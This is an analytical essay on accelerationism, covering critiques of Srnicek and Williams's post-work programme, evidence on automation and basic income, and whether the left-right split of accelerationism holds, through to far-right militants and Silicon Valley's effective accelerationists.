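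Hatherley made the same two points in the London Review of Books. He thought care work very hard to automate, and he wanted to know what the robots would be made of and where the materials would come from. According to him, the book's answer on ecology is that people with more leisure would consume less. Srnicek and Williams offer some support for this in *The Future Isn't Working*, with an estimate that the United States would use 20 per cent less energy if its working hours were closer to Europe's. But the estimate does not count the energy that the replacement machines would need.

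Jon Cruddas, then the Labour MP for Dagenham and Rainham, was more hostile. Cruddas (2018), in *The humanist left must challenge the rise of cyborg socialism*, calls the book brilliant but considers it dangerous. He quotes its claim that "there is no authentic human essence to be realised" and its enthusiasm for "cyborg augmentations". He associates these with transhumanism, the wish to use technology to go beyond the human condition, and calls transhumanism "the new eugenics". In his view, equal rights depend on the belief that all people share a common nature, and the left has always needed that belief to resist the treatment of people as commodities.

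Cruddas's comparison with eugenics does not hold, because eugenicists decided for other people who should have children, while Srnicek and Williams want individuals to be free to experiment on their own bodies. He also accuses this part of the left of waiting passively for change, but Srnicek and Williams deny that a post-work world is inevitable. His question about equality is better. If there is no human essence, Srnicek and Williams need another reason why everyone is owed a share of what the machines produce, and the passages he quotes do not give one.

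Three years later, the journalist Paul Mason, whose book *PostCapitalism* Cruddas had also attacked, accused Cruddas and his allies of serving a socially conservative agenda (Mason 2021, *Labour must embrace a post-work future or condemn itself to irrelevance*). Cruddas still lists transhumanism and "a workless future" among the great challenges of the time (Cruddas 2025, *From Crisis to Meaning*).

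### Benanav: too little growth

In *Automation and the Future of Work*, Aaron Benanav disputes the economics of *Inventing the Future*. He groups Srnicek and Williams with Silicon Valley executives and liberal economists who believe that machines are already displacing workers and will soon do nearly all work, that this will be a disaster in a society where people live by wages, and that only a basic income can prevent it. He accepts that there is too little demand for labour, but in a passage that the reference site For Work / Against Work quotes, he blames decades of overcapacity in world manufacturing, which slowed growth and job creation.

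A review of Benanav's *Automation and the Future of Work* gives the example of an economy where output per worker rises by 3 per cent while demand for output rises by 2 per cent. Employers then need about 1 per cent fewer workers. If demand had risen by 5 per cent, they would have needed about 2 per cent more. Benanav adds that productivity has been growing more slowly than it did in the early 1970s, whereas a wave of automation should have made it grow faster.

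Benanav (2020), in *A Low Demand For Labor*, expects bad jobs and more inequality, but no lasting collapse in employment. Between 1985 and 2013, temporary, part-time and other non-standard jobs rose from 21 to 34 per cent of employment in France and from 25 to 39 per cent in Germany. This is very close to what Srnicek and Williams predicted in their article for Labour. Srnicek seems to have noticed the similarity, because he called Benanav's book "a must-read" in an endorsement that the bookseller abe.pl prints, and he had told Butler in 2018 that global capitalism was heading for low growth. They disagree mostly about causes, but this affects the remedy. If weak demand holds investment back, raising the cost of labour may lead to less automation than Srnicek and Williams hoped.

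Benanav's case looks stronger for the past than for the future. *Automation will not abolish work* (2021), from the British socialist group Workers' Liberty, objects that past growth rates cannot show how far a new technology will spread, and that Benanav concentrates on manufacturing although most people in rich countries work in services. His 2019 remark that digital assistants could not do a job without human help is also much less convincing now.

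### What machines can do now

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures this fairly directly. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The index covers only work that people can do and deliver by computer, so it excludes nursing and washing cars. For the kind of work it covers, full automation is a much more practical demand than it was in 2015.

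Employment has changed less. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied American payroll records and found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment since late 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen a similar fall. Gimbel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole. Both studies came out before most of the rise on the Remote Labor Index, so they cannot rule out larger effects since. They do fit the pattern that Srnicek and Williams described, in which people trying to get a secure job are the first to lose out.

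*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt and colleagues, 2024) reports a large randomised trial of cash payments in Texas and Illinois. For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month and another 2,000 received $50. Those who got the larger sum worked about 1.3 hours a week less than those who got $50, and the share in work or looking for it was 2 percentage points lower. They gained leisure, as post-work writers would hope, but they did not get better jobs. This counts against the idea that cash lets people hold out for decent work, though not decisively. The payment was temporary and too small to live on, and a thousand people across two states were too few to make labour scarce enough to force employers to improve their offers.

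The evidence on a shorter week is more encouraging but less rigorous. In *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being*, Fan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries before and after six months of a four-day week on full pay. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and health improved, while 12 comparison companies showed no such pattern. However, the employees reported their own outcomes, and the organisations had volunteered. They also reorganised work before the trial began to free up the time, so at least some employers can meet the demand for a shorter week without waiting for full automation.

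### Who owns the machines

None of this settles who will benefit from automation. Levy argued in 2016 that if the state pays for machines that replace workers and then hands them to corporations, shareholders will benefit. Srnicek largely agreed in 2018, telling Butler that ownership was "absolutely crucial" but that he and Williams had never talked about it when writing the book. He was slightly too self-critical, since their article for Labour does mention ownership, though only in one sentence. As a model, he pointed to the Meidner plan of the 1970s, under which Swedish companies would gradually have transferred shares to funds controlled by their workers.

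In the same interview he predicted that a few companies would own AI and rent it to everyone else, because only they had enough data to train it. His remedy started with ownership of the data. If the public owned the health records used to train a program that detects tumours, he suggested, Google might be only a contractor processing them, and the public would have a claim on the result.

Srnicek's later books take up two of the subjects that critics had found missing. In *After Work* (2023), he and Hester discuss cooking, cleaning and childcare, and argue that household appliances saved much less time than people expected because standards rose too. That is a warning for the whole programme, because it means machines can take over tasks without giving anyone more free time. *Silicon Empires* (2025) is about the struggle for control of AI.

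## Is it fair to divide accelerationism into a right and a left?

The people on either side of the division drew it themselves. Srnicek and Williams directed much of the second part of their manifesto against Nick Land. Land described the same division in his introduction to accelerationism, dated 25 May 2017, two weeks after Beckett's essay came out. In his account, they wanted an anti-capitalist "Left-accelerationism" clearly separated from its pro-capitalist "shadow" on the right. He thought they had failed, but he made clear that he was on the pro-capitalist side.

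Williams (2013) explained the break at length in *Escape Velocities*, a month after the manifesto. He grants that Land's ideas made "a twisted kind of sense" in the 1990s, when communism had just collapsed, the internet was spreading and capitalism had no rival. His main complaint is about freedom. Land wants negative freedom for capital, meaning freedom from human interference. Williams wants positive freedom, the ability to govern oneself. His version is close to Kant's, in which people are free when they act on rules they have reason to accept and unfree when impulse drives them. A man who checks his phone on impulse two hundred times a day is free from interference but hardly governs himself. Williams thinks a whole society can fail to govern itself in the same way, which is why he says that Land confuses speed with acceleration.

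He also borrows two arguments from philosophers. Ray Brassier had argued that if thinking is just another natural process, nothing makes one thought better justified than another. Land would then have no grounds for calling his theory true, even if it excites readers. This is a serious objection. Reza Negarestani had argued that computers work in separate steps and round off what they measure, while nature is continuous, so computation could not produce the runaway process Land predicts. This objection is weak, because although rounding makes the weather hard to forecast, it doesn't stop machines from improving.

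Williams's claim about stagnation now looks wrong. He wrote that the engine of innovation "has run dry" and that the best anyone could hope for was slightly better gadgets. Private companies have since built AI agents that can complete many paid freelance projects to a professional standard. Left accelerationists can still object to where capitalism is taking technology, but they can no longer say that capitalism has stopped producing anything new.

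### Land's argument that a left version is impossible

Land starts from the idea of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating off when a room gets too warm, which keeps the temperature roughly constant. Positive feedback pushes a system further in the direction it is already going. For instance, a cloth manufacturer spends its profits on faster looms, sells cheaper cloth to more customers, and then has more profit to spend on looms. Land sees modern history as one enormous positive feedback loop, in which commerce and industry "mutually excite each other".

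Land then identifies capital with the loop. He writes that capital is "nothing beside the abstract accelerative social factor" and that it sheds its other features, which are incidental. Tyler, in *The Future Takes Care of Itself*, likewise explains that Land describes capitalism less as a market arrangement than as a process that intensifies itself. If Land is right, anything that reliably speeds society up is capital, whatever its supporters call it, so a left programme would either turn capitalist or slow down.

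Land therefore calls the left's distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration "wholly artificial". He told Beckett, in a remark that later accounts quote, that it was "a deep theoretical error" to think self-propelling technology could be separated from capitalism. He also reads the manifesto as an implicit call for Leninism without the New Economic Policy, under which Lenin let private trade back into Soviet Russia in the 1920s.

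Srnicek and Williams reply that capitalism also holds back what it releases, an idea they take from Deleuze and Guattari. But quoting *Anti-Oedipus* would not persuade Land. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, the philosopher Vincent Lê asked him about the book's warnings, and Land said that Deleuze and Guattari had "Absolutely zero authority" for him.

The dispute depends on Land's premise that technology cannot keep accelerating without capitalism. The way Land states this premise makes it true by definition, so it does little to settle the dispute. If a publicly owned economy innovated faster than any market, he would have to call it capital, and Srnicek and Williams could accept that label and still support such an economy.

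The premise can be tested against history, and the record is mixed. Williams points to the American and Soviet space programmes, in which governments pushed technology very quickly towards a goal that no market had set. But he says those programmes collapsed in the 1970s under political pressure and budget cuts, whereas Land's loop is supposed to renew itself without anyone deciding that it should. The left has no example of a non-capitalist economy that kept up rapid innovation for generations. Williams expects political action to release the potential of neglected research, but he doesn't say what would keep people innovating once profit no longer rewards it.

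Land's view that capital simply overrides politics is incomplete. Right accelerationists want to free capital from democratic restraint, which they would hardly need to do if politics were powerless. By treating democracy as a brake, Land concedes that political decisions can slow acceleration. This doesn't show that they can direct it, which is harder.

The division is fair as a first sorting. Anyone who thinks technology and capitalism are inseparable has to accept or reject them together, while someone who thinks they can be separated can ask who should own the machines. The division is also necessary for understanding Beckett's general definition, as Xenogothic quotes it, because that definition includes the belief that nobody can control economic and technological progress. This belief fits Land's theory but contradicts what Srnicek and Williams proposed.

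Land also wrote that left accelerationism had turned back into "traditional socialist politics". He was half right. Srnicek and Williams had given up the label by 2017, but they wanted people to need jobs less, whereas socialists have traditionally demanded jobs.

### Neither left nor right

Some bloggers had already rejected both sides when Beckett's essay appeared. Six weeks earlier, Edmund Berger's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017), on Synthetic Zero, defended unconditional accelerationism, the view that no political programme can steer acceleration. Critics complained that this view "lacks praxis", meaning that it gives people nothing to do. Berger agreed that it rejects praxis in the usual left-wing sense and was willing to call it "anti-praxis", but he denied that it rules out acting in the world. He wanted people to accept that their power is limited and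 that whatever they build will eventually break down.

Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* explains anti-praxis as "de-institutionalised practice", or action that doesn't depend on institutions such as the state. Vincent Garton, another writer in this group, thought people were free to pursue whatever seemed good or interesting to them, as long as they realised they were mainly serving ends other than their own.

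Land welcomed these writers as the brilliant young thinkers carrying on the work. They are in one way more consistent than he is, because they keep his theory that capital runs itself and leave out the politics that fits poorly with it.

The unconditional accelerationists' theory is hard to test, though. In 1987, for example, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and industry complied. They can correctly answer that industry found other chemicals and kept growing. But if they treat every political success as the system adapting to a constraint, hardly any evidence could count against the theory.

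The division also describes accelerationism's history badly, because it came late. According to Xenogothic's *Cute/Acc’s Postmodern Princedoms* (2024), when accelerationism got its name in 2008 it was an attempt to think about capitalism in itself, apart from any relation to human beings. Nobody had yet divided it into wings, and Williams was proposing to set capital free. Brassier co-edited Land's collected writings, which appeared in 2011, and two years later Williams was using Brassier's arguments against Land. These people had read the same books and were often arguing with their own earlier views. The division fits the period from the manifesto in 2013 to *Inventing the Future* in 2015 quite well, but there was only one tradition in the 1990s and in 2008.

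### Philosophers, xenofeminists and Blacceleration

In a talk in March 2013, two months before the manifesto, Srnicek himself drew a different division, between political and epistemic accelerationism. Epistemic accelerationists want to extend what people can know and to connect separate sciences.

Williams names Brassier and Negarestani as its two main thinkers. For Brassier, science gradually strips away people's comforting picture of themselves. Negarestani thinks of reasoning as a kind of exploration, in which people start from local knowledge and find paths to wider views. Peter Wolfendale holds a related position called rationalist inhumanism. He and James Trafford say it aims to separate the core of humanism, which they take to be reason, from the biology and history of the human animal. On this view, a machine that could give and respond to reasons would share what matters most about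 being human.

In *Alien Vectors*, Trafford and Wolfendale (2019) treat this work as the philosophical foundation of left accelerationism. Williams also linked the philosophy to the politics, expecting new knowledge to produce new economic systems, which would in turn produce more knowledge. The connection is looser than they suggest, because a reader could accept all of Brassier's views on reason and still think markets organise an economy better than planners do. These philosophers are on the left of accelerationism mostly because of the people they worked with and their other political commitments.

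The xenofeminists are easier to place politically. Laboria Cuboniks recall in *New Vectors from Xenofeminism* that the six of them met in summer 2014 at a conference on rationalism in Berlin, which Wolfendale and Negarestani had organised. In their manifesto, they call for abolishing class, gender and race, and they reject nature as a justification for anything: "If nature is unjust, change nature!"

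They are clearly on the left, but capitalism is only one of their targets, and they apply the idea of loosening fixed arrangements to sex and gender. Another article, *Xenofeminism*, therefore calls their position a necessary outgrowth of accelerationism. Trafford and Wolfendale also trace it to the feminist Shulamith Firestone and to Land's Warwick colleague Sadie Plant. So one 1990s group helped inspire both a feminist manifesto and the far-right thought of the Dark Enlightenment.

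The artist and writer Aria Dean used the term "Blacceleration" to raise a more fundamental problem. Land expects capital to replace human beings, while Srnicek and Williams want human beings to take charge of what capital has built. Both views treat humans and capital as separate. Dean pointed out that slavery had made people into capital that others owned, traded and borrowed against. The inhuman subject that accelerationists looked for in the future therefore already had a long history.

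Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim's *Prometheus and Gaia* (2022) lists Blaccelerationists separately from the left and the right, and says that Blaccelerationists see this history as both a wrong and a lever for radical emancipation. Dean's objection counts against both left and right accelerationism.

Wielgosz, a Polish writer on French philosophy, thinks the boundaries between accelerationisms are hard to draw because the ideas developed on blogs and Twitter, where people could quickly invent new variants without having to define them.

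### Shared premises and the charge of wanting things worse

Some critics think the left and right wings have too much in common for the division to matter. In his November 2025 preface, Noys argues that left accelerationists took irrationalist commitments from Nietzsche, including an aggressive tone, a taste for myth and a belief in the power of will. He borrows a description from the Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács, who warned against combining left-wing ethics with a right-wing theory of knowledge. Noys admits his earlier work was open to the same criticism.

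Williams gives him some evidence. In *Escape Velocities* he wants the left to use "hyperstition", the Warwick group's word for a story that helps make itself true. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can work this way if it frightens enough customers into withdrawing their money. Williams hoped that attractive pictures of a postcapitalist future would help bring one about. This does resemble a politics of myth, but most political campaigns depend on something similar, and few people would call them all irrational.

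Noys's charge fits the philosophers less well. Williams bases his case against Land on Brassier's defence of reason, and in the same essay he calls Land's position antirational. Noys knows that some people around accelerationism turned to reason and to Hegel, but he replies that even they put too much weight on choice and will, a standard so broad that it is hard to see who could meet it.

Fluss and Frim accuse accelerationists of anti-humanism. In their chapter *Coincidence of Opposites* (2022), they compare accelerationists with ecological pessimists, who seem to want the reverse. They conclude that both groups treat human beings as a "burden" on something supposedly better, which is artificial intelligence for accelerationists and the Earth for the pessimists.

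This is accurate about Land, who was willing to discard the human race because he thought it held back planetary intelligence. It is much less fair to Srnicek and Williams. They deny that there is a fixed human essence, but they asked for free time and a secure income, which only people can use. In *Accelerationism Prometheanism Mythotechnesis*, the artist Simon O'Sullivan reads even Negarestani as attacking a fixed image of the human because that image can restrict thought and politics.

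Shared premises don't make the division false. Hegel's followers split into a right and a left in the 1830s, and their disagreements about religion and the state were real.

Trafford and Wolfendale make nearly the opposite complaint. They think critics wrongly attribute to the left the view that life under capitalism should get worse so that revolution comes sooner. They trace this misreading to Noys's phrase "the worse the better". In their view, every accelerationist wants to speed up good tendencies at the expense of bad ones, and the variants disagree about which tendencies are good and whether they lead out of capitalism or deeper into it. Wolfendale is defending his own side here, but Srnicek and Williams don't call for more misery in the manifesto or in *Inventing the Future*, and their four demands would all relieve it.

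Noys can be right that the two wings share some premises while Trafford and Wolfendale are right about what the left wanted. Trafford and Wolfendale's account also suggests a different way to divide the field. Culp (2018), in *Accelerationism and the Need for Speed*, thinks accelerationists differ most in their attitude to the dialectic, the idea that conflict between opposites drives history forward. By that measure, Land might well belong with Srnicek and Williams, because none of them expects capitalism to collapse from its own contradictions. The other side would include people who want to make social conflict worse, as some did by the late 2010s.

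### Militants and effective accelerationists

Since then, far-right militants have used "accelerationism" to mean provoking social collapse through violence, usually in the hope of building a white state afterwards. Lê reports in *The no-human future* (2026) that when Australia's security agency raised its terrorism threat level in August 2024, its director-general named accelerationists among the threats. Noys compares the militants to the far-right groups in 1970s Italy that used violence to destabilise the country and encourage authoritarian rule. The militants now hold the doctrine that Trafford and Wolfendale said the left had never held.

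The word has also become popular among people who build technology. According to *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, a magazine profile of Land, some in Silicon Valley were talking about "effective accelerationism" by 2022, five years after Beckett's essay. They wanted to remove political and moral checks on technology, above all on artificial intelligence. The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", lists Land as a "patron saint". The profile also says that Noys coined the word to describe Land's vision, but in 2008 Noys was mainly describing French theory of the 1970s. Land's new fame seems to have given him a larger place in accounts of the word's history.

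Noys sees both groups as proof of the strength and persistence of right accelerationism. That is reasonable for effective accelerationists, who, like Land, want governments to leave them alone. But most of them promise that technology will make human life far better, while Land thought it would dispense with human beings.

The militants don't fit the definition. Right accelerationists want capitalism to run faster, and capitalism needs power stations, courts and customers, all of which would suffer in a social collapse. Xenogothic notes that many people consider the far right's use of the term wholly unconnected to the earlier philosophy, while others point to shared influences. Even if some militants have read Land, they want to destroy the social order that the machines he writes about depend on.

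An essay published by the Stanford Humanities Center objects that the left manifesto, with its praise of secrecy and mastery, could pass for a Silicon Valley start-up's advertising. The tone is certainly similar, but effective accelerationists would leave control of AI to the companies that build it, which Srnicek wants to prevent.

The division is therefore a poor guide to the present. Hardly anyone still calls themselves a left accelerationist, and "right accelerationist" could now mean a software investor who opposes regulation or a terrorist who wants to cause blackouts. In Lê's view, both groups have misunderstood accelerationism, because the terrorists expect it to end in a white state and the investors expect something close to paradise.
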